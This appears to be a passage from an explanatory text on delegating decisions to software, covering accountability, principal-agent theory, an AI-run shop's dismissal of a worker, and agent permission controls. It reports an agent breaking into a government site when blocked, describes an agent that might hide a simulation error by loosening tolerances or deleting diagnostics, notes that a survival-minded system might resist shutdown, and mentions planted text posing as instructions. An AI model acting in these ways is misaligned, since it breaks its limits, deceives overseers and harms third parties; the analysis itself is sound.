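# Delegating human power to automated systems: authority, scale and accountability

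## What does it mean to let software decide for someone?

People and organisations have always had others decide things for them, as owners do with managers and ministers do with officials. Over the past half-century they have also given such decisions to software. The best-known objection comes from a training slide that IBM reportedly used in 1979: "A computer can never be held accountable", and therefore "a computer must never make a management decision".

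Nobody has produced the original. Simon Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a Twitter post of February 2017. The 1979 date rests on the word of the poster, who said the image came from internal IBM training and later wrote that a flood in 2019 had destroyed the paper. Jonty Wareing wrote to IBM's corporate archives, where a member of staff searched the collection several times and found nothing. That proves little, since branch offices apparently often made material that never reached the archive. Bonderud's *AI decision-making*, an article on IBM's website, prints the sentence above the words "IBM Training Manual, 1979" but cites no document. Davies (2025), in *Beyond Accountability?*, is more cautious and calls the slogan hard to track down.

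Concern about letting computers make decisions dates back to at least 1964, when a writer named Burck told businesses not to cede decisions to them, according to Fortune's *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* (2024). He argued that smarter competitors would easily beat any firm that did. A 1977 technical report, *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment*, described many managerial functions as already altered or replaced by computer systems.

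The slide's argument depends on an unstated premise, that only someone who can be held accountable may make a management decision. The slide also omits the person who installed the computer. The obvious reply is that this person stays accountable for whatever the machine decides. The strength of that reply depends on what exactly the person hands over to the machine.

### Principals, delegates and accountability

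A landlord might hire a letting agency to pick her tenants, and the agency might let screening software accept or reject applicants. The landlord is the **principal**, the person or organisation on whose behalf a delegate decides. The agency and the software are both **delegates** because each receives the power to decide for her. A **delegation chain** forms when one delegate passes part of its authority to another, as the agency does here. The agency is also the **operator** because it configures the software and sets it running. A landlord who set up the software herself would be both principal and operator. The **developer** is the organisation that built the model or system.

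**Authority** is the recognised right to decide for a principal within limits. **Permission** is what a computer system lets a delegate do, whether or not the principal wanted that. **Discretion** is a decision-maker's freedom to choose when the rules do not settle the case.

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives an example of the difference between what software is able to do and what it has authority to do. Scientists assign a failed physics simulation to an AI agent, an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment card. This agent can read the logs, change the settings and resubmit the job. It might get the run to finish by loosening the tolerance, the margin of error at which the program accepts a calculation, or by removing the diagnostic that reported the trouble.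 The agent has the technical access to do both. It also has discretion to choose which settings to try, but nobody gave it authority to hide a physical error.

People who work with agents appear to care about more than whether the system allowed an action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that they also ask whether the action matched what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened.

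**Accountability** is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can question it and impose consequences. This condenses a definition that Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, developed in 2007 to test whether the people exercising power in the European Union answered to anybody. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor, superior or journalist. The actor must explain to the forum what it did and why, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Later scholarship, such as *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, still divides the relationship the same way.

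Scholars have disputed whether the possibility of consequences belongs in the definition. Bovens thinks it must, because without it the actor is merely supplying information. The consequences can be informal. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, came before a Belgian court and the European Court of Justice after allegations of nepotism, and Bovens also counts the collapse of her reputation and career as a consequence. Transparency is not enough for accountability under his definition, because an agency can publish everything it does without any particular forum having to scrutinise it. The forum does not have to be the principal. A court can call the letting agency to account over a rejected applicant, although the agency was working for the landlord.

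When software takes the actor's place, it can supply something resembling an account, such as a log or a paragraph in which a language model gives its reasons. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, warn that such a paragraph has no necessary connection with the truth, but a forum can at least read it and ask more. The main gap is in the consequences software can face. As DeBardeleben argues, engineers can retrain a system, take away its tools or shut it down, but it has no career or professional standing to lose. A scientist tempted to loosen a check knows they may personally face consequences, and that knowledge helps deter them before they act.

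Future systems might come to value their own continued operation, and penalties could then deter them. DeBardeleben grants this in principle but thinks the risks outweigh the benefit, because a system with a strong interest in survival might resist shutdown or conceal its defects. The slide's first line therefore looks right for the systems in use today. Its second line does not follow, because the people around the machine can still face consequences. DeBardeleben accepts this too, provided the organisation turns its responsibility into controls before the system acts, rather than taking responsibility only in the post-mortem.

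### Using a tool, taking advice, delegating a decision

A landlord who adds up rent arrears on a calculator has not let it decide anything. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) distinguishes activation, such as pressing a factory's start button to run a system that cannot run without that command, from delegation, which transfers a specific function, typically with some acceptance by the receiver. Software can't accept a function in the ordinary sense, so the useful part of this test is whether a function has been transferred.

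Software that only gives advice is a harder case. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) treats this as *cognitive* delegation, in which the software draws an inference, and distinguishes it from *executive* delegation, in which the software makes a choice. A bank officer who reads a forecast of default and then decides on the loan has delegated the forecast but not the decision. If the software sends out the refusal itself, she has delegated both. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) similarly distinguishes decision support, in which an AI agent's errors may influence a human but the agent does not itself act on its environment.

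The distinction between software that advises and software that decides is easier to define than to maintain. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people will stop using their own judgment and simply approve what the system suggests. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that a system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can also gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. The term **automated decision system** therefore covers any software whose output replaces or largely determines a human decision, including software that officially only advises.

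Accounts differ on what a principal hands over along with the decision. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) includes authority, responsibility and accountability in the transfer, whether the delegate is a human or an AI system. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), the principal transfers a bounded capacity to perceive, decide and act, but keeps the authority recorded in the mandate. The narrower account fits software better under Bovens's definition of accountability, because a firm can give a program the power to decide but cannot make it bear the consequences.

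### Authority and autonomy

Authority concerns which decisions a delegate may make, while autonomy concerns how independently it makes them. A thermostat runs all winter without anyone's approval, but it controls only one boiler. A system that proposes which factories a company should close deals with far weightier matters, but it has almost no autonomy if the board votes on each proposal. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) warn against equating authority with autonomy.

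Several scales grade how much autonomy a system has. On the scale in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a system at the lowest level only observes. At successively higher levels it may analyse and recommend, act once a human has approved, act alone within set bounds, and, at the top, also delegate to subordinate systems. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes the same progression by the user's role. A collaborator can take over the work at any point, an approver intervenes only for failures and risky or consequential steps, and an observer has activity logs and an emergency off switch.

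More autonomy need not mean better decisions. Trumpler and colleagues had agents play the beer distribution game, a simulated supply chain in which each stage orders stock from the one before it. Autonomy was only weakly linked to costs. Stages nearer the factory did better with more autonomy, while stages nearer the customer did worse. Results from one simulated game may not carry over to real firms, but they are evidence against treating autonomy as a measure of competence.

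### Three kinds of automated decision system

**Fixed rules.** A library's computer blocks a borrower's card once unpaid fines pass £10. Whoever chose that figure settled every future case, and the program only compares two numbers. It blocks the card even if the borrower ran up the fines while in hospital. There is room for discretion only if a librarian can override the block.

**A learned score.** A lender's software estimates each applicant's chance of repaying a loan. A consultant quoted by Bonderud gives this as an example of a relatively low-stakes use of AI, though the applicant may disagree. The developer chooses what to predict and which records of past borrowers to use, then fits a statistical model to those records. The weight given to each detail about an applicant comes from the data, and nobody writes a rule about the particular applicant. The model turns the applicant's details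 into a number, and the software refuses the loan if that number is below a cut-off set by the lender. The estimate and the cut-off decide the case, possibly without anyone at the lender being able to explain the result.

Suppose someone gives an AI agent a browser and a payment card and asks it to book a family holiday for under £2,000. The agent picks the flights, the hotel and the cancellation terms, and decides which to compromise on when it cannot have them all. Reed and colleagues call this power to choose the solution "solution autonomy", while the user keeps "goal autonomy", the power to set the aim. The agent decides each case as it runs, so nobody can look up its decision beforehand.

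In *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*, Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that much of what passes for autonomy is agents "filling in the blanks we leave for them". Those blanks can be large. Live Science describes an OpenAI agent assigned to research public healthcare spending. When it was blocked from information it was looking for, it broke into an Australian government statistics site in June 2026, though by the available accounts nobody had asked it to.

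Many working systems combine learned scores with fixed rules. The holiday agent might use a learned score to choose hotels and stop at a fixed spending limit, so who made the decision can change from one step to the next.

### The people behind a system

A **supplier** usually comes between the developer and the operator, turning a general model into a product for a particular trade. Reed and colleagues call this firm the deployer, but the EU's AI Act uses "deployer" for the organisation that puts the finished system to use. The last party is the person affected by the decision, who had no part in producing it.

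| Party | What it typically knows | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's limits and known failures, but not all the uses others will find for it | Training, built-in instructions, safeguards |
| Supplier | The product and its intended market, often with less technical skill than the developer | The product's design, added instructions, the settings it offers |
| Operator | The local set-up and the cases coming in | Settings, cut-offs, the system's access, human review |
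| Principal | What the decision is for | Whether to delegate, to whom, and within what limits |
| Person affected | The facts of their own case | What they submit, and whether they complain |

No party sees the whole system, and Reed and colleagues give several reasons why an organisation using one may be unaware of a risk inside it. Another firm may know about the risk but not disclose it, probably for commercial confidentiality, or may not realise that it has created one. Some risks appear only when components from different firms work together.

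People who use or build on a language model can be unable to see all the instructions it follows. The developer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that take precedence over what users type. A supplier or operator can add further instructions without seeing everyone else's, and the user normally sees none of them. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters where information is placed. They gave six commercial models information about 50 demographic groups, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message, and compared how the models described people and ranked groups in 40 scenarios about allocating resources. In every model, placing the information in the system prompt produced more biased descriptions, and it could also push the rankings further from their baseline. These models are now old, and the size of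 the effect may have changed. But a newer model does not by itself make the instructions visible, because they are hidden by the way firms layer them.

The party with control does not always bear the responsibility. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), software providers have in some settings shifted risk management onto end-users, even though some risks are easier to deal with in the underlying model than in each product built on it. A letting agency, for example, can change a cut-off but cannot retrain the model.

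Letting software decide raises three questions. How much of what a human manager or official does when deciding a case can be written down as a rule, a score or a goal? Whose power grows when a principal no longer needs many people to carry out many decisions? And who explains a decision, answers questions about it and bears the consequences when each party knew about and controlled only part of it?

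## What does a manager's authority consist of, and can it be written into software?

A shop manager asks a sales assistant to leave the till and unpack a delivery. The assistant's contract probably doesn't cover deliveries, and it certainly doesn't specify whether unpacking matters more than serving customers at that moment. The manager looks round the shop and decides. Much of managing consists of small choices like this, and staff mostly go along with them. A principal who hands the job to software needs another way to judge what the shop needs, and also needs staff to follow the software's instructions.

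### Why people follow orders

Chester Barnard, who spent much of his career running the telephone company New Jersey Bell, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. People accept an order when they understand it, can carry it out, and believe that it fits the organisation's purpose and, on the whole, their own interests.

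They don't run through that list every time. Barnard's **zone of indifference** is the range of orders someone will obey without considering whether to. The assistant will unpack boxes, sweep the floor or cover for a colleague. Staying an hour late is near the edge of her zone, and telling customers that a recalled heater is safe is well outside it. Barnard thought that better pay and conditions widen the zone, since people put up with more when the job is worth more to them.

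On Barnard's view, a scheduling program can have permission to send everyone a new rota at midnight and still lack authority if the staff don't treat the rota as an instruction from their employer. A weakness of his account is that it counts reluctant obedience as acceptance. A worker who can't afford to lose a week's pay will have a wide zone of indifference for reasons unrelated to the quality of the orders. The account does explain how a manager can lose authority while keeping the job title.

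### The value of choosing late

Herbert Simon turned the zone of indifference into a model in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951), which compares two contracts. Under a sales contract, the buyer pays a fixed price for one completely specified action. Under an employment contract, the worker accepts a set of possible actions in return for a wage, and the employer picks one later, after seeing the circumstances.

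A small example shows what the employer gains by waiting. Suppose busy and quiet days are equally likely, and the assistant's two possible tasks have these daily values and costs:

| Task | Value on a busy day | Value on a quiet day | Cost to the assistant in effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving | £100 | £30 | £10 |
| Unpacking | £40 | £70 | £15 |

If the contract must permanently assign one task, serving is the better choice. It is worth £65 on average and costs the assistant £10, leaving £55 for the employer and assistant to share. An employer who can choose each morning will pick serving on busy days and unpacking on quiet ones. The average value then rises to £85 and the average cost to £12.50, leaving £72.50. This right to choose is therefore worth £17.50 a day, and the employer can offer a higher wage to get it.

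If the assistant had a bad back, unpacking might cost her £60. If the employer still considered only the value to the shop, the flexible contract would leave £50, less than the £55 from a contract for serving alone, so the two of them would do better to leave unpacking out of the job. This illustrates Simon's condition for employment to make sense, which is that the employer can't predict which action will be best and the worker doesn't much mind which one it is.

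An employer who took the bad back into account would never order the unpacking, even on a quiet day, so the assistant could safely let her decide. Simon thought a worker would accept a lower wage from an employer she trusted to consider her interests. The value of discretion to both sides therefore depends on what the person using it cares about, which matters a good deal when the choices are made by a program that has been given someone else's goal.

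### Why nobody can write the whole choice down beforehand

If a shop had only two kinds of day, the employer could write into the contract that the employee serves customers when it is busy and unpacks stock when it is quiet. Real shops have more kinds of day. If the right instruction depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a colleague is off sick or the freezer is failing, there are 1,048,576 combinations. A computer can apply one formula to all of them, but somebody has to know which instruction is right for each combination, and the 20 facts have to include the one that matters that day.

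Economists call a contract **incomplete** when it does not cover some of the circumstances that may arise. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) called the power to decide whatever a contract leaves open "residual rights of control", and treated ownership as consisting of that power. For example, if no contract covers whether a shop opens in a snowstorm, the owner decides because it is her shop.

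A contract can have gaps even when both parties foresee the problem. The owner and the assistant may both know that the assistant is curt with customers, but a contract can't make her pay depend on it if neither could prove it to a court. Software is more limited still, because it can respond only to facts that reach it as data. A camera over the door records when the assistant arrived, but not what happened in her kitchen at six that morning.

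Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole (1999) objected, in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, that people who can't describe future events may still be able to agree in advance on how much the outcomes would be worth to them, and that a clever enough contract can work from those values. The nearest equivalent in software is to give the program a goal instead of a list of situations and let it find the action that serves the goal best. That helps only if the principal can put a value on every outcome, including those she has never thought to value.

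Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield (2019) argued in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that the goal engineers give an AI system is an incomplete contract. Human employees fill the gaps in their contracts with law, custom and a sense of what others would find outrageous, but a program built to maximise a number has none of these. The argument predates the current generation of language models, which have learned a great deal of custom from their training text. An AI agent today can usually tell that "keep costs down" is not an instruction to stop paying the staff, but it may not always apply what it has learned at the right moment.

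### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes **formal authority**, the right to decide, from **real authority**, effective control over decisions. Real authority goes to whoever has the information, so a manager may have the right to decide every case and still decide hardly any of them.

In their model a principal and a delegate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The principal succeeds with probability E and the delegate with probability e. A principal who is informed makes her own choice. If she is uninformed and the delegate is informed, she approves the delegate's proposal, because choosing blindly could be disastrous and their interests overlap enough to make approval the better bet. If neither knows anything, nothing happens. The delegate in effect decides whenever the principal is uninformed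 and the delegate is informed, which is a share of cases equal to

(1 − E) × e.

Suppose a manager examines 5% of cases and the system has a proposal in 99% of cases. Out of 1,000 cases, the manager decides 50, the system in effect decides about 940 (0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%), and about ten get no decision. The manager would have to examine almost half the cases to bring the system's share down to half.

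The same model predicts that the manager won't want to check a system that almost always has an answer. Her own best choice would give her a benefit B, and the delegate's choice gives her, on average, a fraction α of B. If the delegate has a proposal with probability e, an extra bit of checking is worth (1 − eα)B to her, not counting the time it takes her. When α is 0.95, checking is worth 0.525B with a human assistant who has a proposal half the time, and about 0.06B, roughly a ninth as much, with software that has one 99% of the time.

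However, one respectable argument for leaving delegates alone doesn't apply to software. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a human delegate works less hard when the principal interferes, since there is no point in preparing a proposal that she is likely to override, and this gives her a reason to hold back. Software doesn't work less hard when a manager checks it, however many cases she looks at.

The model behind the 94% figure assumes that a delegate who makes a proposal has actually found out which project is good. Scoring software produces a number for every case, even when it has almost no relevant information, and language models nearly always suggest something. If a system has good grounds for a proposal in only 60% of cases but makes one in 99%, a manager who approves them all still hands over 94% of the decisions. However, she is no longer the careful principal of the model, who approves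 only informed proposals. The formula measures how much she has handed over but doesn't show whether doing so was sensible.

### One lateness policy in three forms

Suppose a shop requires staff to arrive on time and may dismiss anyone who is repeatedly late without good reason. A human manager can apply this policy as written, but a developer who wants software to apply it has to put it in another form. There are at least three to choose from.

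The simplest is a fixed rule, which large employers already apply to their staff. Burleigh (2026) reported in *Target is starting to track employees' unexcused lateness and absences* that the American retailer has brought in a points system under which staff who reach 12 points lose their jobs. In the imaginary shop, the software adds a point whenever somebody clocks in more than five minutes late and dismisses them at 12 points.

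The developer could instead tell the software to maximise the shop's income over the next six months. Each hour of late opening loses the shop £40 in sales, and replacing a worker costs £1,000. The software forecasts each worker's lateness and dismisses anyone whose expected losses, minus any extra sales they bring in, exceed £1,000.

Or the owner could hand the matter to an AI agent with plain-language instructions to keep the shop open during its posted hours, deal fairly with lateness, allow for good reasons, and dismiss people only as a last resort.

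We can test the three on some hard cases. A worker who already has eight points is 40 minutes late five days in a row because of a bus strike. Another worker's daughter starts six months of hospital treatment, which makes him an hour late every Tuesday. Two workers are late equally often, but one is the manager's friend and the better salesman.

| Case | Fixed rule | Objective to maximise | Plain-language mandate |
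|---|---|---|---|
| Bus strike | Dismissal on the fourth day | No dismissal, if the software has data on the strike | Probably excused, if the agent learns of the strike |
| Ill child | Dismissal on the twelfth Tuesday | Dismissal at once: 26 hours at £40 is £1,040 | Probably excused, for an unstated length of time |
| Favoured worker | Same treatment for both | The better salesman stays and the other may go | Depends on what each worker tells the agent, and on any hints from the manager |

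The fixed rule doesn't account for why someone was late. The owner can add an exception for strikes, but it won't cover a burst water main that closes the road the next month. She can also have the software count only *unexcused* lateness, as Target's policy does, but then somebody has to decide what counts as an excuse, which brings back most of the discretion that the points removed.

Given the objective, the software handles the strike well, because the strike will end and the forecast for next month is fine. It does worst on the sick child, because the father's lateness is easy to predict and the formula has no term for the girl. The owner could add one, such as a £500 penalty for dismissing the parent of a sick child, but she would then have to defend the figure. If strikes recur, software that learns from attendance records may also come to favour people who live within walking distance,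 which would give the owner a policy on where her staff live that she never adopted.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out the general form of this problem for human employees. When a job has several parts and pay depends on the ones that are easy to measure, employees put less effort into the rest. The shop has numbers for punctuality and sales but not for training the new starter or calming down an angry customer.

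The great attraction of the plain-language mandate is that it keeps the reasons, but it makes decisions less predictable. Nobody can say beforehand how many Tuesdays are too many, because "keep the shop open" and "allow for good reasons" can conflict and the mandate doesn't rank them. Two fathers with the same trouble may get different answers depending on how they word their messages. The agent also has to find out about the strike or the hospital, and often the only person who can tell it is the one with the most to gain.

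A human manager might instead start the father's Tuesday shift at ten, so that he is no longer late. None of the three forms rules this out, but the software would need authority over the rota as well as over discipline. A developer who thinks of lateness as a disciplinary matter may never connect the two.

Managers also use rules by not enforcing them. *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (1954), based on Alvin Gouldner's study of a gypsum mine and its factory over several years, describes supervisors who overlooked small offences and got cooperation in return. A supervisor who lets a man off for being ten minutes late on Monday can ask him to stay behind on Friday. Software that applies the rule every time leaves the supervisor with no favour to offer, and so does software instructed to be lenient, because workers are then excused without owing anything in return.

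Many employers will buy this software rather than write it, and the supplier will already have chosen the length of the grace period and the list of acceptable excuses. Michele Molè, a labour-law scholar, calls this arrangement "boss as a service". Through its default settings, the supplier decides some of what the employment contract leaves open, which used to be up to the employer, even though the worker has no contract with the supplier.

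### The case for taking discretion away

The human manager has compared well so far mostly because the imagined one was kind, and plenty of managers aren't. The discretion that lets a manager move a father's shift to ten o'clock also lets her repeatedly reprimand someone she dislikes for being four minutes late while her friend arrives at noon. She can't do that under a points system unless she can edit the clock records. In *Economy and Society* (1922), Max Weber argued that decisions by calculable rules, "without regard for persons", distinguished modern administration from rule by favour. Trade unions have bargained for written disciplinary steps for much the same reason.

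There is decent evidence that managers overrate their own judgment when they make exceptions. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. A statistical model turned the answers into a recommendation, which managers could overrule. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. The more often managers overruled the recommendation, the sooner their hires left, which suggests that they were following bias or misplaced confidence more than private knowledge. The study concerns hiring, and length of stay is only one measure of a good employee, so it can't show that a points system would dismiss the right people. But it does mean that anyone who assumes a manager's look round the shop always improves the decision should have to provide evidence.

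Rules also take little effort to apply. In *Rules versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow (1992) described the choice between rules and standards as one of timing. Whoever writes a rule does the thinking beforehand, while whoever applies a standard such as "without good reason" does it afterwards, case by case. Working out a rule is worth the effort when the same situation comes up thousands of times. Ordinary lateness comes up that often, but a child's hospital treatment doesn't in any one shop.

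But a fixed rule restrains merciful managers as well as spiteful ones. The Conversation describes how automated processes dismissed a worker named Diallo after his previous manager failed to renew his contract on a new computer system. His current managers could neither explain the dismissal nor overrule it. The article attributes this to a badly designed old system and argues that real artificial intelligence, with some built-in knowledge of personnel matters, might have saved him. Perhaps it would have, but so would giving his managers the power to stop the process.

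The button for making exceptions allows some favouritism back in, and a principal has to choose how much to tolerate. An organisation can make these exceptions visible by requiring whoever presses the button to record their name and reason.

People subject to a rule can also help to write it. Wikipedia's ClueBot is a program that evaluates contributors' edits and sometimes overrules them. University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes a study of weeks of public argument from when Wikipedia was deciding whether to approve the bot. Contributors objected, and the developers refined the bot's rules, limited its authority and set up formal ways to challenge it. The bot was catching about 70% of problematic edits at the time. The process fits Barnard's account of authority, since the contributors were settling which of the program's decisions they were prepared to accept. However, a shop assistant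 with rent to pay has less bargaining power than volunteers who can leave.

### Luna and Andon Market

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents on real tasks, has tried the plain-language mandate on real employees. On 1 April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, and put an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, in charge. Luna was told to spend less than $100,000 and make a profit, according to SFist (2026), although the founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, didn't expect one.

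Luna, the AI agent that managed a store for Andon Labs, had broad authority. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna a corporate card, internet access, email, a phone line and the feed from the security cameras. Luna picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural, advertised jobs and hired the staff. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports about 20 interviews of five to 15 minutes each. Luna's blog post *On Running a Real Business* lists orders of tinned seafood and greeting cards among the decisions that no human approved first. Luna referred broken tools and strategic doubts to "the Board". An agent's description of its own independence is not strong evidence, but the news reports describe much the same division of work.

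Andon Labs kept some powers for itself. It employs the staff and guarantees their pay, and in its launch post, quoted by Fortune (2026), it promised that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgement alone, adding "For now." A separate monitoring system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the company when the agent breaks a rule.

Some other powers were given to nobody. In June, while Luna was offline, two visitors from a Boston hospital tried to buy something. The employee in the shop couldn't take their cash or their card because no one had authorised it, according to The Next Web's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). The visitors spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email, and their mugs arrived broken. The employer in Simon's account keeps the right to choose later because she will be there to use it, whereas at Andon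 Market the employee was the only person who could see the circumstances and had no right to choose.

### A handbook that disappeared

Luna also wrote the attendance policy, after somebody asked whether the shop had workplace rules. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could bring a formal written warning, and further lateness could bring reduced hours or dismissal. The policy was fairly sensible, much like one a human manager might copy from a template. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human* gives its terms and long extracts from the company's logs.

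The handbook then "disappeared" from the agent Luna's memory, according to Andon Labs, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). One worker went on to arrive late for 17 of 23 shifts, and the shop opened 68 minutes late on a Sunday when this worker was there alone. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report in The Decoder, says Luna formally logged six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. When the worker said they would arrive at 10:45, Luna replied that this was "no problem at all" and that the first hour was always quiet, and the worker clocked in at 11:08.

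Taken individually, several of those replies are what a considerate manager might send. But Luna treated each morning as a new case and didn't notice that the worker was repeatedly late. A points system, which needs no intelligence, would have caught this on the third occasion. Luna's later messages suggest that it could reason quite well about a disciplinary case once it had recognized one. Descriptions of authority, including Aghion and Tirole's, tend to start after a case has been identified, but identifying cases is part of a manager's job.

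### Who dismissed the worker?

Reports disagree on whether Luna fired the worker or humans did so on Luna's recommendation, and the company's own words support both accounts. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reproduces the company's Twitter announcement of 14 August 2026 that Luna "decided to part ways with an employee over repeated lateness". The company's longer blog post of the same day also describes the decision as Luna's, but adds, in a passage quoted by The Star, that this was an occasion "where we had to remind her to act".

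The published extracts make the order of events fairly clear. Staff at Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna found the handbook and proposed a documented verbal warning. It advised against dismissal because there was "no prior formal step on file", but offered to go further if the staff saw a reason it had underrated. The staff then told Luna that formal conversations with the worker had already taken place. Luna looked at the record again and recommended parting ways. Humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna had advised that a conversation would be best, which in practice meant a human had to hold it.

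The Next Web instead reports that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training in the months before. The logs are better evidence than this account, which is hard to reconcile with Luna's own statement that the file contained no formal step. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* and Mint both report that a human told the agent about the earlier warnings.

Andon Labs dismissed the worker on Luna's recommendation. The company was the employer and approved the decision, and one of its people delivered it. In a later note to "the Board" about the worker leaving the shop unattended, Luna called the dismissal a "separation already greenlit", which fits a manager who needed someone else's approval.

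Formal authority is therefore settled, but real authority is less clear. By Petersson's account of the company's role, Luna has a fair share of it. According to News Anyway, he told Business Insider that the lab would step in if a decision were illegal or unethical, and that it had seen no need to in this case. If the lab would have accepted a verbal warning just as readily, the choice between a warning and dismissal was Luna's.

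The sequence of events makes that hard to believe without more evidence. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the lab was fully informed about this case. Its staff knew about the lateness, remembered the handbook that Luna had forgotten, and supplied the fact that turned a warning into a dismissal. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, wrote that the agent seemed "led to this decision" by the people behind the project. If an assistant manager proposed a warning, heard from the owners that there had already been warnings, and then proposed dismissal, they would be taking a hint. It is also possible that the staff were only correcting the record, and that any competent manager would have changed the recommendation on learning the same fact. The extracts don't show which explanation is right.

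Luna's authority over the staff was also weak in Barnard's sense. Barmann reports that the worker asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed, then changed its mind, and the worker bought them anyway. A colleague told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called his supervisor "a damn near non-entity". He didn't seem upset by the dismissal and was more worried that the shop wasn't making money. By NDTV's figures, the shop's bank balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months.

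### How much one dismissal can show

Andon Labs replayed the dismissal on seven leading AI models, and its announcement said that "most models would have done the same". News Anyway mentions the replay but gives no results for any of the seven. If the replay began after the handbook had been found and the warnings recorded, even a unanimous result would show only what models recommend once people have assembled the case. Luna's weakness was in the preceding weeks, when it missed a case that anyone keeping count would have seen.

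Changing the model doesn't seem to have fixed this. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the launch and, by the company's account, on Claude Opus 4.8 when it recommended the dismissal, though The Next Web names the older model. In July, after the dismissal, it was running on the newer Claude Fable 5. An employee warned that month that they would be half an hour late, then opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna logged "no issue". Luna was quicker to hire, a contrast the company drew in the title of its blog post, "AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire". To replace the dismissed worker, Luna recommended a candidate who had missed the first interview and may not have been qualified.

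The company also stands to gain from describing this as the first dismissal by an AI boss, which makes a much better headline than a start-up dismissing an assistant for lateness after consulting software. Barmann calls the shop a stunt with no clear purpose beyond marketing Andon Labs. The short announcement left out both the reminder and the human review. The blog post did include the reminder, along with logs that make Luna look foolish, but Andon Labs loses little by showing the faults of AI agents because finding them is its business.

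The firm describes the dismissal as "a single event", and one shop with a handful of staff can't show how often an AI manager would be too soft or too harsh. Petersson thinks a human boss would have acted much sooner. He also worries about the opposite failure, excessive harshness, and told the magazine Inc. that developers are increasingly training models to pursue goals ruthlessly. Luna was not ruthless in this case, since it let a worker keep the shop shut in the mornings for months even though its mandate was to make a profit.

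A better design for the lateness policy would probably combine the forms. A simple counter could flag the third late arrival, an agent could collect the reasons and suggest a response, and a person with authority over both the rota and the contract could decide what to do. Andon Labs ended up with something similar by accident, with its own staff counting the late arrivals.

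## How is an AI agent given authority in practice?

Andon Labs gave the AI agent Luna authority through written instructions, which included a budget, and through access to things such as a corporate card. The written instructions are weaker because Luna could have lost its budget the same way it lost its own staff handbook. A spending limit on a card applies whatever the agent remembers.

Anyone who sets up an agent makes a series of choices like these. For each one, they either instruct the model to stay within a limit or have another computer system enforce it, and the two can look the same from the outside.

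### What an operator sets up

Suppose Priya, an office manager, wants an agent to buy supplies. She first writes instructions about what to buy, from whom and for how much. The model usually follows these instructions, but it reads them together with everything else it encounters on the job, including suppliers' emails and web pages. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that plain language works for describing a task but is too unreliable to be the only control. People disagree about what counts as "sensitive data", and an outsider can plant text that the model mistakes for an instruction.

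The agent also needs a **credential**, which is a password, key or token that proves to a service who is asking. If Priya lets the agent log in as her, it can do everything she can do on the supplier's website, including changing the delivery address, and the supplier can't tell them apart. A separate account for the agent can have fewer permissions, and the agent's orders show up under its own name.

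The agent is also given tools, which are functions it can call to search a catalogue, send an email or place an order. The model only produces a request, and ordinary software carries it out or refuses, which makes it possible to enforce limits. In Claude Code, a coding agent, the operator can write rules that allow an action, deny it, or make the software ask a person first. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software checks "deny" rules before the others, so an "allow" rule can't override them. A rule can hide a tool from the model or block only some uses of it, such as deleting files. Anthropic says that the software enforces these rules, while written instructions only affect what the model tries to do.

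Permission rules offer protection only once someone has written them. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns staff that Claude Code starts with no file restrictions, so a command the user approves can reach protected university data or authentication keys. A user who agrees to have a folder tidied has probably not agreed to give access to such data or keys.

Priya can set spending limits, approval points and logs in either form:

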